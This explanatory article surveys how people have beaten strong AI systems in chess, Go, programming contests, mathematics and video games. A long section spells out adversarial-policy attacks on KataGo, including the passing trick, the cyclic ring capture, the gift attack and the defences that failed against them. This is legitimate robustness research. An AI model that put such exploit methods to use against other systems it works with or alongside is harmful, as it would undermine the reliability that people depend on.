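# When People Beat Strong AI Systems: The Record and How Long It May Last

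## What counts as a person beating a strong AI

A person beats a strong AI system by finding a move, an answer, a correction or an idea that the program missed, on a task the program does at least as well as the best people. The earliest famous contests were in chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue by four points to two in 1996 and lost the rematch a year later. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, the world champion at the time, lost to a program running on an ordinary desktop computer, and nobody has staged a major match of this kind in chess since. In Go, Lee Sedol of South Korea lost to the program AlphaGo by four games to one in 2016, and Ke Jie of China lost all three of his games in 2017. Competitive programming followed in 2026. People still find things that strong programs miss, and how much those finds amount to depends a good deal on what one counts.

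### Strong systems, teams and centaurs

A strong AI system is a program that, in ordinary use, performs a task at least as well as the best people of its time. (Philosophers use the term differently, for a machine with a mind.) Many claims of "human-level" AI rest on a lower bar. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Many researchers use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or collaborators, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), so their results depend on who took the test. A chess program could match the average adult and still lose to most club players, so beating it would not count as beating a strong system.

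Complementarity is the case in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the standard definition. Measure the average error, or loss L, of the person, of the AI and of the two as a team on the same set of cases. The team achieves complementarity if

L(team) < min { L(person), L(AI) }.

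Suppose a radiologist misreads 20 scans in 100, a program misreads 10, and the radiologist with the program's advice misreads 14. The program has helped the radiologist, but the hospital would have done better with the program alone. For complementarity, the radiologist and program together would have to misread nine or fewer. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call this synergy and split it into two conditions: the team must beat the person, and it must also beat the AI, which is the harder condition to meet when the AI is strong.

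Two poor predictors can satisfy the definition by doing slightly better together than either does alone, and nobody can tell whether a team has met it until the correct answers are known. Ferrario and his co-authors also object that it leaves out how large the gain is and how much time and effort it takes.

A centaur is a person, or a team of people, who works with an AI and makes the final decision on what to play or submit. The word comes from chess. In 1998 Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a single player consults engines, the programs that evaluate positions and choose moves. Freestyle chess, in which teams could combine several engines and several people, arose separately, according to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026). Centaur teams consistently took first place in eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024),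 although chess programs were already stronger than any person. The term has since spread to software. In Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that software engineering was in its "centaur phase", which he thought might be very brief.

The word "centaur" describes only a way of working. A centaur who overrules the engine at the wrong moments plays worse than the engine would alone.

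### Four kinds of human contribution

- Defeating the system in play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against the program KataGo after a head start of two stones.
- Giving a better answer to the same problem. At the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, a programming contest in Tokyo, Przemysław Dębiak of Poland outscored an OpenAI model on a ten-hour optimisation task.
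- Correcting an AI error inside a team. A doctor with the right diagnosis keeps to it when the program proposes a wrong one, which Campagner and colleagues call "corrective overriding".
- Redirecting the work, by choosing the question or extending an AI's idea. After an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about points in the plane at distance one, the mathematician Will Sawin read the proof and saw that a single prime number could do the work of the several that the model had used, as Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, recount.

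Only the first two are victories in the ordinary sense. Corrections have to be counted alongside the cases where a person wrongly overrules the AI. If the doctor fixes six of the program's errors but changes eight of its correct answers to wrong ones, the team gets two more cases wrong than the program would have alone. Redirection does not diminish the AI's achievement. Sawin's idea simplified the argument, but the model still produced the disproof.

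### Tests for a case

Five questions settle most of what a reported win is worth.

1. Was the AI strong when it happened?
2. Did both sides have comparable time and computing power?
3. Did the person use AI?
4. Did the AI get another try later?
5. How many attempts went unreported?

Kasparov's 1996 victory fails the first test because Deep Blue was not yet as strong as the best players. KataGo in 2026 passes. It had a crushing record against professionals even when it gave them two stones, and the newspaper Chosun Ilbo cited that record as a reason to take Shin's wins seriously, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). A case is of little use without a date, because AI systems get stronger afterwards. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes from centaur chess that a human contribution that was valuable alongside an imperfect program may become neutral or harmful alongside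 a better one.

Shin's match looks weaker on the second question. He had five hours a game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The organisers also stopped the program from calculating while Shin was thinking, and the two stones gave him a lead of about 17 points before the first move, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported. He lost the first game and won the other two by 4½ and 11½ points, less than his starting lead. The match supports only the claim that the best living player can beat KataGo with a two-stone head start when the program has 20 seconds a move. That was more than most observers had expected of him, but it doesn't show who would win an even game.

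The time limit can decide who wins. In *PaperBench* (2025), a test of reproducing published AI research, OpenAI's model o1 led the human participants in the early hours but trailed them after 24. With a ten-hour limit, the AI would have won. The model and the result are now old, but time limits matter as much as ever. The cost of computing matters too, though developers often don't disclose it. Sakana AI did, reporting $1,300 when its programming agent finished first against 804 people in an AtCoder contest.

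It is hard to find out whether a person had AI help, and in mathematics it can also be hard to tell how much human help an AI had. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the entries in a public register of AI work on Erdős's problems, with data to the end of June 2026. The register gives two counts for each category, with 116 or 132 collaborations with significant human involvement and 57 or 61 results by AI standing alone. Collaborations lead by about two to one, but the two sides are roughly level if the AI side also includes two smaller categories with little human involvement, in which the AI's result overlapped with or built on existing literature. The split also depends on what volunteers counted as "significant" human involvement.

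Few human wins get a proper retest, but the AtCoder final did. After his 2025 win, Dębiak wrote, "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)" A year later, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), an OpenAI system won the same division by a wide margin and then won the other division too. Dębiak's win remains a valid result for 2025.

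That final is useful for the fifth question too, because everyone's score is known. OpenAI's model finished second, behind one of the twelve human finalists and ahead of the other eleven, all among the best in the world. Most human wins come without such a record, so nobody knows how many strong players lost to an engine in private before one of them found a way to win.

### Why human wins are over-reported

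Once a program is plainly stronger than people, its losses are more likely to make the news than its wins. Suppose a program wins 99 of every 100 games, and newspapers cover every human win but only one in fifty AI wins. Readers will see about one human win for every two AI wins, and may well conclude that people still win a third of the time. A human win also gives reporters a named hero and a story, which an engine's thousandth routine win does not.

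News reports tend to omit a match's conditions as the story spreads. The Chinese report of Shin's match quoted above mentioned the two stones in its headline. In South Korea, 이데일리 left them out of its headline, *신진서, 최강 AI 카타고 꺾었다…1패 뒤 2연승 ‘인간의 역전승’* (2026), which hailed a human comeback against the strongest AI. By September, PC Gamer had published *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, which opened by calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. That was wrong, because an amateur had beaten KataGo repeatedly in 2023 with an exploit, a way of making a strong system fail again and again without being better at the game.

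Coverage of a human win can also continue after an AI wins the rematch. In November 2026, months after the AI's victory at AtCoder, 홍 (2026), in *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*, profiled Dębiak in a Korean newspaper as the man who took on AI and won. The article's summary acknowledged that the rankings of people and AI can change.

Some reported human wins come from tests that no human took. First Proof, an independent project, gave AI systems ten research problems in June 2026. Husain (2026), in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*, and 王 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, reported the result as a human win. But each problem came from a mathematician who had already solved it, so the human score was ten out of ten before the test began, with a different specialist for every problem and no common time limit. The best single system solved six. At least one system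 gave a passing answer to seven of the ten, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem, according to Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. It would be just as fair to call this a strong showing by the AI.

Company announcements create a bias in the other direction. Terence Tao, a mathematician, complains in the same essay that with AI results in mathematics "successes are announced and failures are not". Developers often leave out the number of attempts, the human help and the computing cost. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". To correct this, they chose 68 open problems in advance, gave every model the same budget of $300 per problem, and published all the results. In the first round, in 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent and four other models scored zero. The two biases do not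 cancel out, because press coverage makes people look better at tasks they have already lost to AI, while company announcements make AI look better at tasks it is just learning to do.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Match report | One person beat one version of a program under stated conditions | How often that would happen again |
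| Tournament record | How people, programs and centaurs ranked over many games | Whether human skill or better hardware and engines made the difference |
| Repeated contest | Whether a human lead survives the next generation of AI | What more time or money would have done for the loser |
| Table of mathematical records | Who holds the best proven value, open to anyone's checking | How many people and programs tried and failed |
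| Case report | How a correction or an idea came about | How common such cases are, or what the AI would have found next |
| Blind test | Skill on problems whose answers the entrants cannot look up | Skill on other kinds of problem |
| Designed attack | A weakness that others can reproduce | That the attacker is better at the task |
| Controlled experiment | Whether adding a person changes the average result | Whether the effect holds for other tasks, other people or newer models |
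| Theory | When a team could beat its better member, and when it cannot | Whether real people and programs meet the conditions |

Controlled experiments come closest to showing whether a person adds anything, because they can compare a person, an AI and a team of both. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) made this comparison, with all three arms starting from the output of a standard stock-ordering algorithm. A person made the decisions in the first arm, a language model made them in the second, and a person worked from the language model's output in the third. Averaged over three versions of the task, the team scored 0.534 and the better of the other two arms scored 0.484. This gain of about 10 per cent is far larger than chance would explain and meets the definition of complementarity. The result comes from one task and a language model that is no longer new.

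*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses a stricter standard than the usual one. It compares the team, case by case, with whichever of the person or the AI did better on that case. Theory alone shows that a team that only picks between the person's answer and the AI's can match this standard but never beat it. If the radiologist and the program in the earlier example never misread the same scan, the standard is zero errors, while the usual definition would require the team only to make fewer than ten.

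## Experiments that searched for weaknesses in Go programs

In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested whether a program far stronger than any human Go player could still lose to a simple strategy. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), they report that it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, which was set to play well above the level of the best humans. One member of the team, a strong amateur, then learned the method from the game records and won with it without a computer's help.

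### Groups, liberties and capture

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board.

An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can never capture a group with two eyes, because that would require filling both at once. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group dead when its owner can no longer save it, even while its stones are still on the board. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

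KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network proposes likely moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. The search plays out promising sequences and runs the network again at each new position. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and overtakes the best human player at about 128 visits a move. At 512 visits, they put it more than 600 rating points above the top-ranked player of the time. These figures are rough because they rest on a chain of results between programs, starting from 20 games that another program, ELF OpenGo, won against four leading professionals.

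### Training an opponent for one program

An adversarial policy is a playing strategy trained only to defeat one fixed opponent. Strong Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary in this experiment learned by playing against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning. The adversary trained only on its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to copy it.

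The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but they could not see its weights. When the adversary's search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to choose the reply. In the games themselves, the adversary could only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

The researchers raised the difficulty in steps, because an untrained adversary that played only the strongest version of KataGo would lose every game and learn little. The adversary started against an early, weak version and moved on to a later one each time it was winning more than half its games. When it reached the strongest version, the researchers gradually increased that version's search, up to 131,072 visits a move.

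The attack took about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100, a data-centre chip, or some six years. KataGo's own training had taken at least 15,881 days on the same chip, so the attack used at most 14 per cent as much computing. An earlier snapshot of the adversary, trained with 7.6 per cent as much computing as KataGo, already won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attack needed little computing compared with building a better Go player, but far more than a hobbyist could pay for.

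### The passing trick

The first adversary from this process took much less compute to train, 0.13 per cent of what KataGo's training used, and was much less interesting. It claims one corner of the board and scatters stones through the rest. KataGo's network puts its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent and passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. KataGo loses because the computer rules used in the test give a player no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. On average, it predicted after its final move that it would win by 134.5 points, but it lost by 86.

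Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them before counting, so the win looks like a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo was trained under these rules and that they configured it to play by them. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, but the trick stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits a move. The researchers also wrote a rule that kept KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the outcome, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They then restarted the training against the patched program.

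### The cyclic attack, move by move

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then captures it. It never uses the passing trick. The team's Go expert closely analysed one game in which the adversary played White and KataGo played Black at 1,600 visits a move.

1. By move 9 the adversary has opened with weak, unusual moves. KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at more than 90 per cent, and a strong human in its seat would also have a large advantage.
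2. At move 20 the adversary begins a small group in one quarter of the board that any normal player would call dead. Elsewhere it stays close to the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo.
3. At move 74 it starts to put the dead stones to use. KataGo's stones have closed in around them, and over the next hundred or so moves the adversary slowly closes in around KataGo's stones. These now loop round the small group and join up with themselves.
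4. At move 189 KataGo can still save the ring with a simple move, and would then win by a huge margin. Someone who had played for only a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere.
5. From then on nothing can save the ring. The game runs for another 109 moves, with no chance for KataGo to recover.

In games like this one, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99 per cent until very late, then collapses, often a single move before the capture. By then the game has usually been lost for several moves. The expert examined 25 wins against KataGo with moderate search and 25 with ten million visits, looking for the last move at which KataGo could still have won. On average, that move came about six moves before the capture with moderate search and about eight with ten million visits.

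| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The results in the table are for KataGo without the rule against early passing. More search clearly helps, but KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The expert also picked ten lost games and went back to the position in each where KataGo had made its decisive mistake. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten. In five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits.

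### Why rings cause the error

David Wu, who created KataGo, has offered an explanation, most fully in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack on the forum LessWrong. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, so each layer passed information mainly between neighbouring points. A natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. This gives the right answer for a chain of stones or a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the total comes back to where it started, and the network counts the same liberties two or three times. The ring then looks very safe even when it is nearly out of liberties.

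To count exactly, the network would have to keep track of which points it had already included, and its training did little to teach it that. Wu guesses that large rings whose safety is in doubt come up in fewer than one game in a thousand.

There is decent evidence that the ring itself causes the errors. Wu found that in many of the misjudged positions, the error goes away when the ring is broken and the rest of the fight is left unchanged. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This altered the score by at most a point and left the best moves the same, yet many KataGo versions' evaluations changed dramatically. None of this proves that the network double-counts, and Wu put his confidence in the broad explanation at a little over 70 per cent.

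### Wins by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. According to the LessWrong post, he is about amateur sixth dan, which is below professional level and roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. The project's page *Human games* gives his results.

- Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and at that time the strongest program on the KGS Go server. In the game he lost he did capture the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere.
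- He won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero, a separate program, at 4,096 visits a move.
- He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move. The page shows one win against each and gives no number of attempts.
- He beat JBXKata005 after giving it a head start of nine stones. A top human player with that advantage would beat practically anyone, human or machine.

Pelrine's win over KataGo at 100,000 visits followed the adversary's plan. By move 36 he had placed the small inner group, and by move 95 he had arranged the position so that KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in the ring around that group. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. In the method the LessWrong post describes, the player makes a small living group in the program's territory, lets the program encircle it, and lightly surrounds the encircling stones. The player then starts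 filling those stones' liberties even if the race looks hopeless, because the program will usually play somewhere else.

The trained adversaries are poor Go players. Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. The team also put the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search treated all human opponents as if they were KataGo, which may have weakened its play. The researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since it also did badly against some other versions of KataGo.

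The novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice, as in rock-paper-scissors. An exploit depends on this kind of loop. If the adversary had been a stronger player than KataGo overall, it would have beaten the novice too.

### Defences and new attacks

Wu began to repair KataGo in December 2022. He spent several hours choosing positions with rings from the adversary's games, added contrasting versions with different numbers of liberties, and started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from these positions. By May 2023 the original adversary won only 6 per cent of its games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 against KataGo with search. The researchers trained the adversary for another 1,155 chip-days. It then won 47 per cent of its games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. Its win rate against the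 old KataGo fell from 97 to 56 per cent.

A follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's own, which by then had been running for a year and a half with a growing stock of positions. For the second, in each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, to test whether convolution caused the weakness.

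All three programs lost to newly trained adversaries.

| Defence | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-chosen positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-chosen positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
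| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained afresh | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not involve a ring. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to take one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group that KataGo had counted as dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a signal that marks the forbidden moves. The attack took 6 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training. It is much less effective when KataGo searches more deeply.

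The cyclic attacks differ mainly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and people find them all about equally easy to handle. But what KataGo learned from one variant did not carry over to the next, even after nine rounds of training.

The transformer result counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution. The transformer program was weaker than KataGo, though at 32,768 visits it reached about the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5 per cent of their games when the transformer program used 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play training causes the weakness. A program that plays only against copies of itself may develop a flawed way of judging groups that those games never expose. They did not test that idea directly.

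The defences had some effect. Against the program from the nine rounds, the newly trained adversary's win rate dropped from 81 per cent at 512 visits to 4 per cent at 4,096, and more training did not raise it. Any fixed attack is also easy to defend against. But in these experiments the adversary always trained last, against a finished program that could not change, whereas a human player who lost a ring in one game would watch for it in the next. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while someone is attacking it, and faster ways of generating varied attacks to train on.

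### KataGo in 2026

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it once misjudged, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". He said fights between groups vary in too many ways for examples to cover them all, so KataGo will still misjudge some unusual combination with a large enough ring. He added that people can often grasp the idea after only a few cases.

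The first transformer networks joined KataGo's main training run on 25 August 2026, according to the project's training site, where the developers describe them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The site gives no results for rings. Given how the earlier transformer fared, the new design alone is unlikely to have removed the weakness, but Wu's added positions may help these networks more than they helped the old ones. Training a new adversary against them would test this.

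Shin Jin-seo's match win in July 2026, with a two-stone head start, was different because the reports describe ordinary strong play. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, calls him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. In the second game, according to 羊城晚报, Shin chose a long opening pattern called the flying dagger to settle a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reported that the third game had no big fight in the middle.

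The flying dagger was once a weak point of Go programs. Wu had repaired KataGo's handling of it by adding a large collection of variations to the training. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built was not trained on such a collection, and the weakness reappeared when the professional Ryan Li played the pattern against it, according to the game notes in *Adversarial policies in Go*. Nothing suggests that Shin relied on this sort of error. Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone handicap to win a match against KataGo, while an amateur who knew about rings could beat a version of it after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

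### Whose discovery was it?

Pelrine won his games by exploiting a weakness he had not discovered himself. Nobody on the team knew about it until they had trained the adversary. Professionals and enthusiasts had practiced against KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had ever exploited it.

People did much to steer the search. Michael Dennis, one of the team, had inspired the project with a board position he built by hand. Any competent person can win from it by following one simple rule, but when KataGo played both sides, the side that should have won lost 40 per cent of the time. Tony Wang devised the search method that draws on the opponent's network, and Adam Gleave suggested raising the difficulty in steps. The team's decision to block the passing trick and train again led directly to the cyclic attack.

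One commenter on the LessWrong post called its framing misleading, because a KataGo-style program using a lot of computing power had found the winning strategy and people had only carried it out. The post's author replied that chess players often prepare with computers, and that a player who beat Magnus Carlsen by using a flaw a computer had found in one of his favorite openings would still have beaten Carlsen. The commenter was not fully persuaded, and considered it a borderline case if the player had queried a perfect simulator of Carlsen millions of times.

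The author makes the stronger argument about the games themselves. Pelrine could not memorise a sequence of moves, since each opponent played differently. He had to extract an idea from the game records and work out how to apply it in each game, and it worked against Leela Zero, which the adversary had never trained against. But the commenter is right about the discovery, which took years of chip time and unlimited access to a frozen opponent. The case is strong evidence that a person can use an exploit once it is known, but much weaker evidence about whether people could have found this one unaided.

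### Are these programs superhuman?

The LessWrong post takes its title from the claim that a program is not superhuman if strong human players can reliably beat it. Its author had assumed that any program at this level must have mastered liberties and living groups, which are among the first things a beginner learns. An earlier version said that Go was no longer "solved", and readers objected that a game is solved only when perfect play is known, which was never true of Go on a full-sized board.

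A commenter also objected that the flaw might be unique to KataGo, but later withdrew the objection. The adversary won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, but it had not trained on either program, and Pelrine had beaten Leela Zero by hand. Wu reported that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, all badly misjudged test positions with rings. Other players have since used the method against FineArt, a Chinese program.

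Wang and colleagues still call KataGo superhuman, referring to its results against ordinary opponents. Tseng and colleagues also use the word, but add a separate test, human robustness, which requires that nobody be able to make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. KataGo easily passes the first standard but fails the second. The right standard depends on the use. A player reviewing a game needs good judgement of ordinary positions, which KataGo has, while someone staking money on KataGo against all comers needs it to meet the second standard as well.

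Ratings cannot settle the matter, because they depend on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. One of the researchers behind the paper calculated in the comments that a player who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's top-ranked human would rate among the best 250 players. The adversary wins that often against ELF OpenGo, which is stronger than any human, but it loses to a novice.

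## Blind spots that players found in chess, poker and video-game programs

The cyclic attack on KataGo took years of chip time to find. Players have also found weaknesses in strong programs on their own, during a game or while studying positions. Often the only evidence is a single game, and developers usually replaced the program before anyone could repeat it. In poker, however, researchers can calculate a minimum for how much a program would lose to an opponent who knew its strategy.

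### Lee Sedol's move 78

Lee Sedol had lost the first three games of his match against AlphaGo before they played the fourth in Seoul on 13 March 2016. Each side had two hours, plus three overtime periods of one minute. Lee, playing White, took territory in the corners and along the edges and let AlphaGo build up the top and centre. AlphaGo was very good at winning by many small gains, and Lee apparently wanted one big fight to decide the game. He began invading at move 40. By move 76, commentators thought his position was hopeless.

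At move 78, Lee wedged a stone into AlphaGo's position in the centre. Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, had not expected it and called it a "divine move". AlphaGo replied badly but still estimated its chance of winning at 70 per cent. That estimate did not collapse until move 87, and AlphaGo then played a run of very bad moves. Lee was ahead by move 92. AlphaGo resigned after move 180, as its developers had set it to do once its estimate fell below 20 per cent.

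The commentator David Ormerod suspected that AlphaGo's search was at fault. AlphaGo cannot follow every sequence of moves, so it drops those that look unpromising and may drop a winning move with them. He thought the bad moves that followed were typical of programs that search this way. AlphaGo also aimed only to maximise its chance of winning, so once it was behind, it had little reason to prefer a narrow loss to a wide one.

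Nobody had yet analysed AlphaGo's calculations when Ormerod wrote, but a chess engine has shown the same kind of delay in finding a winning move. *Chess AI* (2021) examines how Stockfish 14 handled a composed endgame known as Plaskett's puzzle. White can force checkmate in 30 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side), yet Stockfish at first rated White almost three pawns behind. In a corrected version of the puzzle, it found the winning move only after reaching a nominal depth of 37 half-moves. Shortcuts that concentrate the search on promising lines caused the delay.

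AlphaGo won the fifth game two days later, despite an early mistake. Michael Redmond, an American professional, thought the program might have missed a long sequence that human players learn as a single pattern.

### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five, a program that controlled all five players on its side, beat the reigning world champions two games to none. OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days to find out whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently.

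Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against the program, and 29 of the teams won 42 games between them. The program's win rate of 99.4 per cent includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some before play had properly begun. People won about 1 per cent of the other 4,117. At least one team must have won more than once, and it may have found a repeatable trick or just been very good. The public also played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of its 117 characters and without certain items, which kept out many situations the program had never met.

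A weakness from earlier in the program's training is easier to explain. At that stage it sought large group fights and fell far behind if the other team avoided them. The final version still relied on group fights, but when it was losing it avoided them and gathered resources.

OpenAI trained a second version from scratch in May and June 2019, using about a fifth as much computing. It won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. But the Go experiments showed that a program can beat a strong opponent and still lose to a much weaker one, so we can't infer from this result whether the 29 teams' methods would still have worked against the second version.

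In January 2019, Grzegorz Komincz, a Polish professional who plays the strategy game StarCraft II as MaNa, beat DeepMind's program AlphaStar in a live game. He had lost five games to earlier versions, which saw everything visible on the map at once. The version he beat had to move its view around the map, as a human player does. MaNa flew a small force into AlphaStar's base, withdrew it when the defending army came back, and sent it in again when the army left. AlphaStar kept marching its army back and forth while he built a stronger one.

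DeepMind had tried to prevent this kind of failure by training AlphaStar in a league where, according to Berner and colleagues, agents learned to beat particular groups of other agents. OpenAI Five, by comparison, trained against current and older copies of itself. Later in 2019, a new version of AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league on the game's public server. MaNa's win was a single game against a version with a new way of seeing the map, which is too little evidence to tell whether he had found a lasting weakness.

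### Chess fortresses

A fortress is a chess position in which the side behind in material sets up a defence that the opponent cannot break. Typically, the pawns block each other, the stronger side's king has no way in, and the defender always has a harmless move. The game is then a draw, no matter how many extra pieces the stronger side has.

A well-known example is a study by a composer named Rudolph, which Winter, in *A Chess Fortress*, traces to the March 1911 issue of the magazine *Chess Amateur*. White has two bishops against two rooks and a bishop, and all sixteen pawns are still on the board. White draws by giving both bishops away. ssancheh, in *Stockfish struggles under this beautiful artistic puzzle*, a forum post, gives the moves:

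1. White moves a bishop to a4 with check, and Black's king takes it. (If the king goes to c4 instead, the bishop checks again from b3, and White can keep repeating the position.)
2. White advances the pawns on the b, c, d and e files in turn, each with check, and the king has to retreat towards its own side of the board.
3. The king takes the second bishop, and White moves the f-pawn forward one square.

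White's pawns now form a wall across the whole board, with a black pawn stuck in front of each. Black's rooks and bishop cannot get past, and White just moves the king back and forth. By the usual count of one point for a pawn, three for a bishop and five for a rook, White began seven points behind and is now thirteen behind.

An engine looks some number of moves ahead and estimates who is winning at the end of each line. Extra material normally wins, so the estimate gives it a lot of weight, whether programmers wrote the formula by hand or a network learned it from games. In a fortress, the engine rates the same side as far ahead at the end of every line, and searching deeper doesn't change the estimate. The rules allow a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but that is 100 half-moves away, well beyond the depth of an ordinary search.

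A post in *Penrose Puzzle*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess, describes how people can instead look for a piece that could break the deadlock, see that the pieces all block each other, and stop. The poster thought that a program written to detect deadlocks could reason the same way and find the answer instantly.

Friedel (2017) reported in *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* that engines still failed Rudolph's test, choosing the wrong plan as White and losing. He contrasted Rudolph's position with one by the mathematician Roger Penrose that had been in the news a month earlier. In Penrose's position, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against a king and four pawns, but most of Black's pieces cannot move and the bishops all travel on dark squares. Engines rated Black 25 to 30 pawns ahead, yet they defended the white side perfectly and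 drew. Rudolph's position is the better test because a wrong evaluation hurts a player only if it leads to a wrong move.

Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who had worked on Deep Blue, told Friedel that he had suggested a remedy years before. If several of the best moves have exactly the same evaluation, and it stays the same, the engine should treat the position as unwinnable. As far as he knew, nobody had tried it. He guessed that programmers weren't interested in something so rare, or were lazy.

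Engines improved gradually. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested whether engines could classify 53 positions as wins, draws or losses. The positions were mainly fortresses, blocked positions and variations on Penrose's. With 20 minutes per position, Stockfish 8 (2016) classified 32 per cent correctly and Stockfish 15 (2022) classified 57 per cent. With two minutes, the figures were 30 and 42 per cent, so the extra time helped the newer engine much more.

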